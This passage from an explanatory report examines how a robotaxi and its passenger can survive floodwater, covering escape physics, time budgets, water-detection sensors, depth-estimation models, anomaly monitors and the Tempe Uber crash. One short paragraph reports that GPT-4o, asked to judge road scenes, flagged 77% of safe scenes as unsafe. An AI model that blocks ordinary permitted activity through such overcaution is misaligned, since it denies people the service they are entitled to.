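where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a door one metre wide, 0.3 metres of water gives about 440 newtons and 0.6 metres gives about 1,770, or 400 pounds. Someone pushing at the edge opposite the hinges has to overcome about half of that. Giesbrecht's own figure, in the University of Manitoba's *Good Morning America* item, is up to 500 pounds with water a foot or two up the door. In Dutch trials in 1972, subjects faced forces of up to 750 to 1,000 newtons and could not open the doors even immediately after the car hit the water.

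Waiting for the car to fill, so that the pressure evens out and the door opens, works badly in a modern car. Giesbrecht (2016), in *The Evidence Base for a New “Vehicle in Water” Emergency Dispatch Protocol*, points out that the boot holds air too, so the pressure on the doors persists after the cabin has filled and the passenger has taken a last breath. He told WHYY's *What to do if your vehicle is submerged in water* that there are "no good scenarios where waiting increases your chance of survival". Many people believe they should wait, as Dutch rescuers advised in the 1930s, when cars had high rounded roofs that could trap air.

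Giesbrecht's sequence is to undo seatbelts, open windows, free the children and get out. Windows come before children because the power may fail. He estimates that electric windows will probably work for 15 to 60 seconds after the car enters the water, so an adult who spends the first half-minute on a child's harness may be unable to open a window. Test results vary. In a Dutch test of 19 car models, the windows worked properly in only two after contact with water, while in American trials the windows of cars on a lake bed still worked. With several children, the oldest goes first, because an older child can hold on to the car outside while the adult frees the others.

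Unlike the cars in these experiments, a car on a flooding street stands on its wheels while the water rises, often slowly, which helps the passenger get out. If the bottom of the door is 0.3 metres above the road, water 0.4 metres deep presses on only the lowest 10 cm of the door. The passenger can open it with a push of about 25 newtons at the handle side and step out. The one-minute limit applies once the car floats or rolls into deeper water.

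WFMY News 2 gives the usual advice for a car trapped in fast-moving water, which is to stay inside and climb onto the roof if water rises in the cabin. Giesbrecht's advice differs because he is dealing with a sinking car. Six inches of fast-moving water can knock an adult over, so a passenger who steps out of a stable car into a strong current may be worse off. In a still pool like the one in the dip, leaving early is much safer.

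### Glass that will not break

If the windows will not open, the passenger has to break one. Giesbrecht warns that a phone or the heel of a shoe will not break the glass, and that kicking it out is very difficult. Someone with no other choice should kick a side window with both heels near the edge closest to the door hinges, where the glass is more stable.

Purpose-made tools are better, but whether they work depends on the type of glass. Tempered glass shatters into small pieces. Laminated glass has a plastic layer that holds it together and helps keep people inside the car in a crash. AAA's *Vehicle Escape Tools are a Lifesaver* (2019) reported that most of the tools AAA tested broke tempered side windows but none got through laminated ones, and that one in three 2018 car models had laminated side windows. According to *Tough Break*, a Cars.com article on the tests, four of the six tools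 cracked the laminated glass without making a way out. Two of the three hammers failed even on tempered glass.

Car owners can find out what kind of glass their windows have and keep a suitable tool within reach, but someone who hails a robotaxi for a 15-minute trip is unlikely to do either. An operator could fit at least one side window that a passenger can break and mount a tool beside it, though replacing laminated glass would give up the protection it offers in crashes, which are much more common than floods.

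### The time budget as a formula

Let D₀ be the depth of the water at the first usable sign of danger, D<sub>c</sub> the critical depth and r the rate at which the water rises. The time budget is then

T = (D<sub>c</sub> − D₀)/r − (t<sub>sense</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>act</sub> + t<sub>leave</sub>)

The first part is the time until the water reaches the critical depth. The second is the time needed to notice the danger, choose a response, carry it out and get clear of the car. T is therefore how long the passenger can delay and still get out in time. If T is negative, the response will finish too late.

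Suppose the robotaxi in the dip is standing in 0.15 metres of water, about the height of a kerb, and that the critical depth is 0.4 metres, the still-water limit for a large passenger car. Suppose also that the passenger needs two minutes to get out: 15 seconds to notice the water, 30 to decide, 15 to open the door and 60 to wade to dry ground. Consulting a remote assistant first adds another two minutes. The rates of rise below are also assumed, because the actual rate depends on the rain, the slope and the drains.

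| Water rises by | Time until 0.4 m | Time budget, leaving without advice | Time budget, asking for advice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm a minute | 25 min | 23 min | 21 min |
| 2.5 cm a minute | 10 min | 8 min | 6 min |
| 5 cm a minute | 5 min | 3 min | 1 min |
| 10 cm a minute | 2.5 min | 30 s | −1.5 min |

In the slower cases, a passenger has plenty of time to ask for advice. If the water rises 10 cm a minute, a passenger who asks for advice before getting out will still be in or near the car when the water reaches the limit. They could still survive, because the limit is cautious and the door will probably still open, but from then on the car may start to move.

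Roadside help would arrive too late in every row of the table. The passenger in Atlanta received an estimate of 54 minutes. Even if the water rose only 1 cm a minute, it would be 0.69 metres deep by then, more than enough to lift the rear of the Yaris. The water would have to rise more slowly than about half a centimetre a minute for the car to stay within the limit for the whole wait.

A current leaves less time to get out because it lowers the critical depth. At 2 metres per second, the limit for a large passenger car falls to about 0.22 metres. If the water is rising by 2.5 cm a minute, it reaches the limit in three minutes instead of ten. The current also makes it harder for the passenger to stand. Shand and colleagues cite an older Australian limit for pedestrians of 0.4 m²/s (depth multiplied by speed), which water 0.2 metres deep reaches at 2 metres per second.

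An error in the depth has a similar effect. If the car underestimates the depth by 10 cm and the water is rising at 2.5 cm a minute, it overestimates the time left by four minutes.

### A passenger with no driver

In an ordinary taxi, the driver is likely to notice water coming in, tell the passenger to get out and perhaps help them. A robotaxi passenger has to notice the water and escape alone, or with only a voice from the car's speakers to help. Medical Xpress (2019) described a survey in which most respondents had heard of cars sinking but did not know an effective way to escape.

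Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, contains the company's passenger safety plan. The screen in the car lets passengers call Rider Support, lock the doors, or ask the car to pull over. They can also dial 911 from the app. Support agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds and can see live information about the trip. They may also contact passengers if the car's diagnostics suggest a problem. The plan mentions natural disasters among the dangers outside the car, but its sections on support and adverse events give no instructions for a passenger in a car taking on water.

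Waiting 60 seconds for customer service to answer may be acceptable in slowly rising water, but in a car that has started to float, it would use up nearly all the time in which the windows will open. Emergency services take longer to arrive. Giesbrecht gives an American average of 6.5 minutes for an ambulance to reach a serious urban crash.

What the agent says matters as much as how fast they answer. In 2001 a woman in Florida drowned in her car after the emergency dispatcher focused on finding her location and keeping her calm until rescuers came.

 

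Dispatchers have since adopted a protocol for telling callers how to get themselves out. A Rider Support agent following an ordinary breakdown script would confirm the location, reassure the passenger and send roadside help, but would repeat the dispatchers' earlier mistake of not explaining how to escape.

Some passengers need more time at every stage of the formula. A sleeping passenger may not notice the water until it reaches their feet. If the water is rising by 5 cm a minute and they wake after four minutes, the three minutes available have already passed. The car could shorten that delay by sounding an alarm as soon as it detects standing water around it, though it may fail to detect the water. A blind passenger may feel the car stop without knowing why. Waymo offers extra audio cues about, for example, why the car is yielding, and could use the same feature to warn of water.

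A passenger who can't climb through a window or wade may not be able to leave early without help, and the best response may be to move the car while it can still drive. Waymo sends people who request a wheelchair-accessible vehicle a van with a human driver, but passengers with other disabilities may well be in a robotaxi. In California, children under 18 must ride with an adult account holder, who can help them, but an adult with two small children in car seats would have only one minute to get everyone out.

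### Locked doors

Locked doors help protect passengers who are alone at night or threatened by someone outside, and they help stop children from opening a door in moving traffic. In water, however, a locked door delays the passenger's escape and can keep rescuers out altogether. Dutch researchers once advised drivers to leave their doors unlocked for this reason, but McDonald and Giesbrecht note that automatic locks have made the advice largely useless.

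Rescuers are often bystanders. McDonald and Giesbrecht collected 133 news reports of vehicles in water from 2004 to 2009. The reports gave 120 outcomes for vehicles that were upright and only partly under water. Bystanders started the rescue in 50 of these cases, emergency services carried it out in 25, the occupants got themselves out in 33, and 12 ended in death. News reports are not a representative sample, but these suggest that it is useful for a stranger to be able to open a door from outside.

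An ADS could unlock the doors when the car is stopped in water, but a false alarm could unlock them beside a large puddle while someone outside is trying to get in. A more cautious design would let the passenger open the door from inside at any time, and would release the outside lock only when the water reaches the floor or a remote agent confirms the flood. Any door with an electric latch would also need a mechanical release that works without power and that a first-time passenger can find in the dark.

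The car could also lower a rear window while it still has power. This adds little risk if the car is standing on the road and the water is well below the glass. It is riskier once the car floats. In the Manitoba trials, cars with open or broken windows or damaged frames went under in 30 to 37 seconds, while intact cars took 1.2 to 2.5 minutes. An open window helps a passenger who is ready to climb out, but if the passenger is asleep or strapped into a child seat, it may only make the car sink sooner.

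## Detecting water on the road and judging its depth

To protect a passenger from rising water, an ADS has to detect the water and estimate its depth. Detection is easier, because water changes how the road surface reflects light and laser pulses. Estimating depth also requires knowing the height of the road underneath, which muddy water hides. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (2026) that driverless cars, like people, can struggle to tell how deep a puddle is.

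### What cameras, lidar and radar pick up

The light that a camera records from a flooded road has four sources: the mirror-like surface, the roughness of that surface, particles in the water, and the bottom. Only light from the bottom shows the road itself, and mud blocks most of it. The surface also reflects more strongly at a distance. Let θ be the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, θ<sub>t</sub> the angle of the light once it has bent into the water, and n the refractive index of water, about 1.33. Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017), in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, use the standard equations for the share of light that the surface reflects:

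R<sub>h</sub> = [(cos θ − n cos θ<sub>t</sub>)/(cos θ + n cos θ<sub>t</sub>)]²

R<sub>v</sub> = [(n cos θ − cos θ<sub>t</sub>)/(n cos θ + cos θ<sub>t</sub>)]²

R<sub>h</sub> applies to light that vibrates horizontally and R<sub>v</sub> to light that vibrates in the vertical plane. For a camera 1.77 metres above the road, as their camera was, the average of R<sub>h</sub> and R<sub>v</sub> is about 14% at a distance of 5 metres, 58% at 20 metres and 80% at 50 metres, so a distant flood looks like whatever it reflects.

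Water on an open road mirrors the sky, so software can search for patches of sky colour below the horizon. NASA Tech Briefs (2012) reports that this works beyond about 20 metres. Closer in, the water's own colour dominates. A different detector, which works up to 30 metres away, looks for a steady change in colour from the near edge of the water to the far edge. Both were meant for open country. On a city street, water can also reflect buildings, trees and brake lights, and an earlier colour classifier from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory labelled still water as vegetation where it reflected trees.

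Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of changing colours by using polarising films. They put a horizontal film over one lens of a stereo camera and a vertical film over the other, so that water would look different in the two images. In drives along a country road and around a car park, the system detected water more than 100 metres away. On the road, it correctly marked 86% of the water pixels, but only 38% of the pixels it marked as water were water. Wet ground also polarises light, and the software often mistook it for a puddle, so a car that braked for every such patch would be almost useless in the rain.

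Lidar has a different problem, because smooth water reflects most of a laser pulse away from the car, whereas dry asphalt scatters it in all directions, including back to the car. The NASA engineers found that returns from water were usually too weak to detect, and proposed treating missing returns as a sign of water. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns*, a 2022 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how some pulses return indirectly, after reflecting off a mirror-like surface and hitting something nearby. A lidar that assumes every pulse travelled in a straight line may then place a wall or a parked car below the road.

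A gap in the lidar data can show where a smooth surface begins and ends, but not how deep the water is, because a film of water and half a metre of it can deflect the pulse in the same way. The NASA engineers thought lidar could in principle measure depth where the bottom sends back a detectable reflection, but such a reflection is unlikely in brown floodwater. A gap can also occur where there is no standing water, because the asphalt is too dark or too far away to return a pulse, or because heavy rain has scattered it.

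Radar works better in rain and fog because its wavelength is much longer, about 4 millimetres at the usual 77 gigahertz. But many objects act as mirrors at that wavelength, according to *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020). Calm water does too, and it absorbs most of the signal that enters it, so very little comes back from the road beneath. Radar can still help to show that a road is wet. In laboratory tests, Viikari, Varpula and Kantanen found that water changed the radar return from asphalt (*Automotive Radar Technology for Detecting Road Conditions*), and Bouwmeester, Fioranelli and Yarovoy (2023) proposed using road returns that engineers normally discard as clutter. However, being able to detect wet asphalt does not mean that radar can distinguish a flooded road from a wet one.

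Fuad and Qian (2026) write in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* that the perception systems of driverless cars are largely unable to detect standing water and cannot estimate its depth. The first claim is overstated, since the robotaxi in San Antonio detected the flooded lane before driving into it. The second is closer to what Chou said.

### The Brisbane recordings

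Researchers have had little data for testing flood detection from a moving car. A collection of 985 puddle photographs was a main benchmark for years, but it stopped being publicly available when its storage service closed. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) offer a replacement, the Flooded Road Environments Dataset. As far as they know, it is the first driving dataset to combine several kinds of sensor and focus on water hazards.

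The team recorded most of the dataset around Brisbane, Australia, after a major flood in early 2025. A person drove a Renault Zoe as close to the water as was safe while the car recorded from front and rear cameras, a 64-beam lidar and a precise positioning system. The recordings show puddles at Mount Cotton, a running stream at Pullenvale, and serious flooding at Cambogan, Dairy Creek and Holmview. Months later the team recorded the same roads dry, except at Mount Cotton. The dataset holds about 5,340 samples taken roughly ten times a second, or about nine minutes of driving.

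For each front-camera image from the flooded runs, the team marked every pixel as water hazard, road or other. They used software to carry the labels from one frame to the next, then checked and corrected the results by hand. The lidar often returned no points from most of the water, so they did not label its data directly but supplied a tool that projects the returned points onto the image and gives each one the label of the pixel it lands on.

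They then tested five trained models on the images. They added a component to DeepLab V3, a general image-labelling network, to direct it to reflections, and trained it on the flooded Mount Cotton recording. The other four were already trained: two versions of GA-Nav for off-road terrain, V-Flood for urban flood video, and a YOLOv8 model trained on water images.

The score is intersection over union. If P is the area a model marks as water and G the area that really is water, then

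IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

Suppose a flood covers 1,000 pixels and a model marks 1,000 pixels, half of them in the right place. The overlap is 500 pixels and the combined area is 1,500, so the score is 500/1,500, or 33%. The table gives the average score at each site.

| Model | Mount Cotton | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Pullenvale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with reflection component | 86.88 | 31.06 | 6.93 | 18.82 | 17.99 |
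| GA-Nav (RUGD training data) | 21.78 | 13.59 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 20.83 |
| GA-Nav (RELLIS training data) | 23.0 | 0.56 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 7.62 |
| V-Flood | 30.31 | 19.37 | 43.42 | 19.77 | 19.53 |
| YOLOv8 | 19.22 | 12.35 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 24.88 |

DeepLab's 86.88 comes from the recording it trained on, so it mostly shows that the network could learn those images. At the other sites it scored between 6.93 and 31.06. Its training images showed puddles on one road on one day, while the other sites had wide sheets of floodwater and a running stream. The reflection component may have lowered the score further at Pullenvale, since moving water breaks up reflections.

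On the four sites that neither model had trained on, V-Flood averaged about 26 and DeepLab about 19, even though DeepLab had trained on pictures from the same car and camera. Variety in the training pictures may matter more than how closely they match the car's own view. The benchmark can't confirm this, because it has no run that trains a model on four of the sites and tests it on the fifth.

Even the low scores may overstate how well some models detect water. Malone and colleagues give full marks for an image with no water if the model detects none. This is reasonable, since a car should also recognise a dry road, but a model that never detected any water would still score 25 at a site where a quarter of the images were dry.

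All five models use only camera images, while a robotaxi company has far more footage and can combine it with data from other sensors. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a Waymo detects water. They do show how misleading a good result on a familiar road can be, including in a company's private tests.

Malone and colleagues stress that all the models had trouble detecting water further away. At Cambogan, DeepLab missed most of the flooding at what they call a moderate distance, then marked it fairly well once the car was close. They also stress that the models marked dry road as water, often where there was a shadow or the surface was uneven. On a public road, these false alarms could cause phantom braking, in which a car brakes for a hazard that does not exist.

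### How far ahead the car must recognise the water

A car that recognises water only at close range may already be going too fast to stop. If it travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and brakes at a rate a, it stops in a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

At 40 mph, the speed limit on the San Antonio road, v is 17.9 metres per second. Suppose the car needs half a second to process the images and apply the brakes, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. It travels 9 metres before the brakes act and another 40 while stopping, about 49 metres in total.

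NASA's close-range detector can detect water up to 30 metres away. A car that first recognised the water at that distance would still be travelling at about 27 mph when it reached the edge. To stop within 30 metres, it would have to approach at about 30 mph or less. Nguyen's polarised cameras have enough range but produce many false alarms. Malone and colleagues do not give "moderate distance" in metres, so their results can't be compared directly with the 49-metre stopping distance, but they cite stopping distance as the reason early detection matters.

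Lidar may not fill the gap. The unit on the Brisbane car has a rated range of 45 metres for surfaces that reflect only a tenth of the light, and a road seen at a shallow angle is harder to detect than a test panel. At 49 metres, a missing return could simply mean the road was too far away.

Distant water also takes up very little of the picture. With a camera like Nguyen's, a flooded stretch five metres long fills about 42 rows of pixels when it starts 10 metres ahead, but between two and three rows when it starts 49 metres ahead. A sharper camera would add rows, but the stretch would still look many times thinner at 49 metres than at 10.

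The car can reduce false alarms by braking only after several images show water, but at 40 mph every extra half-second of waiting uses another 9 metres of road. It can also slow down in heavy rain before it detects any water. At 25 mph, it would stop in about 21 metres on the same assumptions, well within the range of the NASA detector.

### Comparing the water with a map of the dry road

If a car has a detailed map of the road when dry, it doesn't need to see the bottom. The surface of a still pool is level, so the road's height at the edge of the water is also the height of the water everywhere else in the pool. The depth at any point x is then

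depth(x) = h − z(x)

where h is the height of the waterline and z(x) the height of the road on the map.

If a road falls by 3 cm per metre towards the bottom of a dip, and the water begins 15 metres before the lowest point, the water there is 45 cm deep. That is more than the still-water limit of 40 cm that Australian engineers proposed for a large passenger car. The depth estimate depends on locating the water's edge accurately. With Nguyen's camera, one row of pixels covers about 0.3 metres of road at a distance of 20 metres, so misplacing the edge by one row changes the estimate by about 1 cm. At 49 metres, one row covers 1.9 metres and the error grows to nearly 6 cm.

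The car must also know where it is on the map. The Brisbane car's positioning system is accurate to within 5 cm when it receives satellite corrections, but satellite signals are often poor under bridges, where roads tend to dip and flood. A car can fall back on matching camera images with stored pictures of the same road, but floodwater changes the view. Malone and colleagues tested eight matching methods. On dry roads, all eight found the right place every time. On flooded roads, accuracy fell by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points for seven of them and by 18 for the eighth. The test counted any match within 10 metres as correct, so on the slope in the example, a "correct" match could still put the road's height off by 30 cm.

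A map may also be out of date because a flood can wash the road away. The water would then be much deeper than the calculation suggests, with nothing on the surface to show it. The method assumes a level pool, so it is less reliable in a running stream.

This still looks like the most promising approach for robotaxis, which work in a limited area that their operators can map in advance. Malone and colleagues included the dry recordings partly to help others develop map-based methods, but their labels mark only the water's location, not its depth.

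### Reading depth from objects in the picture

People often judge the depth of a flood by the objects standing in it, and software can do the same by multiplying an object's height by the fraction of it under water. Stop signs are useful because their size is standard, and Fuad and Qian cite a method based on them with an average error of about 12 cm. But many flooded streets have no stop sign in view. Cars are more common but vary in size. Pedestrians bend and wade, and few are out in a serious flood.

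A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, can judge depth from whatever objects are in view. Without help, it tends to give plausible but inconsistent depth estimates. A method based on GPT-4 Vision had an average error of 25 cm, more than half the 40 cm limit.

Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation*, improved on this by giving a model a list of standard heights. The model first identifies the objects in a photograph and roughly estimates the depth. The system then looks up the heights of parts of those objects near the estimated waterline, such as a car's bumper or an adult's knee, and the model uses them to estimate the depth again from the photograph. On 654 photographs from New York City and the surrounding area, the average error fell from 15.62 to 8.75 cm. The second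 estimate was better than the first in 69% of cases. The true errors could be larger or smaller, because the estimates were compared with depths reported by the residents who took the photographs.

Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, report that their model, FloodLlama, estimated water depth with an average error of 0.40 cm. For this result, they trained and tested it on synthetic images from a video-game engine, in which they could set the depth exactly. The result shows that a model can learn the geometry of a waterline against a wheel, but not that a car could measure a real flood to the nearest half-centimetre.

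Their test on real photographs was much coarser, since the model only had to sort them into no flood, under 30 cm and over 30 cm. The best version was right 98.62% of the time, against 86.61% for an earlier system. The size of the test is unclear because Fuad and colleagues describe 300 photographs, while Fuad and Qian report the same 98.62% but list 3,034 images.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the best version recognised every flood over 30 cm. With a short prompt, a smaller version placed 17% of these floods in a shallower class. For a car deciding whether to continue, underestimating the depth is more dangerous than overestimating it.

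FloodLlama's training images stop at a water depth of 40 cm, so it has no examples to help it tell 40 cm from 90 cm. Its errors grow above 30 cm as the water covers the wheel arches. Fuad and colleagues say their real photographs include too few night scenes, deep floods and scenes without vehicles, and a robotaxi on an empty flooded street at night could face all three conditions at once. The model also needs more computing power than cars normally carry. There has been little work on detecting floods aboard a vehicle in real time, according to *Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (2026), let alone on measuring their depth.

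### Gauges and other cars

A water-level gauge beside the road avoids most of these problems, because it measures the water directly and works in the dark. With a dry-road map, the car can use one reading to work out the depth and extent of a whole pool. If a gauge at the bottom of the example dip reads 30 cm, the water reaches 10 metres up the slope on each side. Repeated readings also show how fast the water is rising. A rise from 20 to 32 cm in five minutes is 2.4 cm a minute. The car needs this rate for its time budget and can't get it from a single photograph.

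Few streets have a water gauge. Liu and colleagues describe gauges as sparse, costly to calibrate and prone to failure in extreme events, when a car would need them most. Drivers mostly depend on navigation apps instead, but Fuad and Qian note that these show a road only as open or closed, often after a delay. A city could reasonably put gauges at its most flood-prone underpasses, but they would not help with a burst main on an ordinary street.

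Other vehicles can provide evidence of depth almost anywhere. An ordinary car's wheel hubs are about 30 cm above the road, so if a car ahead drives through with water just below its hubs, the water along its path is probably less than 30 cm deep. In Atlanta, Knudsen's robotaxi might have taken the shallower lane if it had judged depth this way.

A driverless car that infers the water's depth from how other vehicles fare has to allow for the kind of vehicle. A lorry or a large four-wheel drive may cross water that would float a small car, and a driver who gets through may have been reckless and lucky. A stalled car is a warning, but it might have broken down for another reason. The safest evidence is a vehicle of similar size and ground clearance that has just crossed in the same lane, though in rising water even that goes out of date within minutes.

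None of these methods measures the speed of the water, and the faster the water, the lower the safe depth. The best average error that Liu and colleagues achieved on real photographs was 8.75 cm, which is 40% of the 22 cm limit for a large passenger car in a current of 2 metres per second. A car could perhaps estimate the current by tracking floating debris between video frames, though at night or in heavy rain it might have nothing to track.

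## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and choosing an action within seconds

An ADS that can't measure the depth of floodwater can still respond sensibly if it detects that the scene is unfamiliar. It can slow down and consult a person or a more capable but slower model. To detect unfamiliar scenes, it needs an unfamiliarity score that it can compute several times a second, and a threshold at which the score triggers an alarm.

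### Scoring unfamiliarity

The simplest score uses the network's confidence. A classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the labels it was trained on, and if even the top label gets only 0.4, the image may be unlike the training data. But the probabilities have to add up to 1 even when no label fits, so a network with no label for floodwater may give almost all of the probability to "road".

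Engineers can also train several networks separately and measure how much their outputs differ. The outputs usually match when the training data was enough to determine the answer and differ when it was not. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Five networks trained on hundreds of wet streets and no flooded ones may all label a flooded street as wet asphalt. Running five networks also takes five times as much computation as running one.

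Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, measure how far a new scene lies from scenes the vehicle has already handled well. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. If e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>N</sub> are the stored embeddings of ordinary scenes and e<sub>t</sub> is the embedding of the present one, their simplest score is

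s(e<sub>t</sub>) = −max<sub>i</sub> (e<sub>i</sub> · e<sub>t</sub>) / (‖e<sub>i</sub>‖ ‖e<sub>t</sub>‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point the same way and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. The score is therefore close to −1 when the store contains a very similar scene, and higher when it doesn't. Sinha and colleagues score each stored scene against all the others and set the threshold so that 95% of these scores are at or below it. If the threshold were −0.90, a new scene scoring −0.97 would pass and one scoring −0.82 would trigger the alarm.

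A distance score can be wrongly high for a harmless street that looks new, or wrongly low for a flooded lane that looks like wet asphalt. Sinha and colleagues try to reduce the first kind of error by embedding a written description of the scene instead of the image. An object detector lists what is in view and a language model turns the list into an embedding, so changes in light or paintwork affect the score less.

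Descriptions can also capture odd combinations of ordinary things. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, give the example of a walking robot on a construction site, where a person on a ladder is a hazard even though each is harmless separately. A description might likewise capture the hazard of a stalled car at a low point in the road, provided it mentions both.

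The most direct method is to show a large language model a description or image of the scene and ask whether anything is odd. Sinha and colleagues compared several methods on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, using hazards that imitated documented failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

| Method | Hazards detected | False alarms in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked about a description | 74% | 19% |
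| GPT-4V, asked about the image, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| Distance between descriptions (Mistral embeddings) | 95% | 5% |
| Distance between images (CLIP embeddings) | 86% | 5% |
| The same, with stored scenes only from other routes | 99% | 57% |
| Older distance score on the car's object detector (Mahalanobis) | 40% | 13% |

The best result, 95%, came from descriptions that used the simulator's own list of objects, which ruled out object-detection errors. This leaves out the hard part of handling a flood, which is getting "deep water" into the description.

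The jump from 5% to 57% occurred because CLIP embeddings mix what a scene means with how it looks, so the method flagged streets simply for being new to it. A robotaxi company can record every street in its area beforehand, which should help. But a violent storm changes how all of those streets look at once, so false alarms would be most frequent when the car most needs a reliable alarm.

Language models can be overcautious too. When Ganai and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether road scenes described in text were safe, it flagged all the dangerous ones as unsafe, but also 77% of the safe ones.

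### How false alarms add up

A car that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of these are false alarms, the car gets 36 an hour. At the 5% rate in the table, it would get 1,800.

Real emergencies are so rare that almost every alarm will be false. If a car meets a dangerous and unfamiliar scene once in 1,000 hours of driving, even the 0.1% error rate would produce about 36,000 false alarms for each real one. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be unusable, and would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

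Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the car's response. If errors in successive images were independent, a 0.1% error rate would produce three in a row only about once in 28,000 hours. The real improvement is much smaller, because images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a shadow that causes a false alarm in one image will probably cause another in the next.

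Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but the monitor misses more real hazards. A better option is to make the first response to an alarm so mild that a false alarm does little harm. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms, and their way of handling them contributed to a death.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the ADS had recorded in the last few seconds before the crash.

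| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
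| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in good time, and the ADS tracked her until the crash. But whenever her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

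The ADS recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told the NTSB it added this delay because a false alarm could trigger an extreme manoeuvre. The operator was looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash.

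After the delay, 0.2 seconds remained before impact, and the automated driving system could no longer avoid the collision. In that situation, it was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually rather than brake fully to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the crash. Braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres, so it could still have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly.

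Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the system reclassifies it, and to brake fully even when braking can only reduce the impact. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

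The ADS could have slowed down simply because the labels kept changing. If an object's label switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" within three seconds, the classifier doesn't recognise the object. The same applies to a stretch of road whose label switches between "wet road" and "unknown". It may also be reasonable for the car to take a second to check an alarm, but it should brake gently while it does.

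### Keeping escape routes open

Sinha and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, which they call AESOP. A fast monitor computes the unfamiliarity score, and a large language model then judges whether the unfamiliar thing matters. Engineers specify several safe places or states in advance, such as an alternative landing site for a drone. The algorithm then repeats the following steps, about ten times a second on their drone:

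1. The planner computes a normal path, plus an escape path to each safe place that is still within reach.
2. It makes every path start with the same command, so the next step along the normal path cannot cut off the escapes.
3. It makes the escape paths coincide for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may need to answer.
4. If the score stays below the threshold, the vehicle carries on. If the score exceeds it, the vehicle sends a description of the scene to the language model and, while it waits, takes only steps that keep the escapes open.
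5. The language model answers "continue" or selects an escape, and the vehicle follows that path.

If u<sup>i</sup><sub>t+k</sub> is the command on escape path i after k steps, step 3 is the constraint

u<sup>i</sup><sub>t+k</sub> = u<sup>j</sup><sub>t+k</sub> for all escape paths i and j, and k = 0, …, K

In practice this usually makes the vehicle slow down. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph towards water that starts 40 metres ahead. It could stop before the water or turn into a side street just short of it, and the language model needs three seconds to choose. At a steady speed the car would cover 34 metres in that time and need another 16 to stop, so it would end up in the water. If it brakes gently at 1.5 metres per second squared, it covers 27 metres while it waits and can then stop in another 6. It can also still make the turn. If the alarm was false, the passenger has lost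 a few seconds.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will reach the chosen safe place within a fixed time after the alarm. The proof assumes that at least one escape exists at the start, that the model of the vehicle's motion is right and that the language model answers within K steps. It also assumes that the vehicle can stay in the safe place indefinitely, which can be false in a flood because a kerb that is dry now may be under water in ten minutes.

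In 500 simulated drone flights, a planner that kept escapes open and allowed for the language model's delay always got the drone to the place the model had chosen. The success rate was 23% for a planner that kept escapes open but ignored the delay, and 15% for one that looked for an escape only after detecting the danger. Success here means only that the drone could carry out the language model's choice, which may not have been a good one.

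A separate test used written scenarios for an air taxi to examine GPT-4's choices. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for an escape in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

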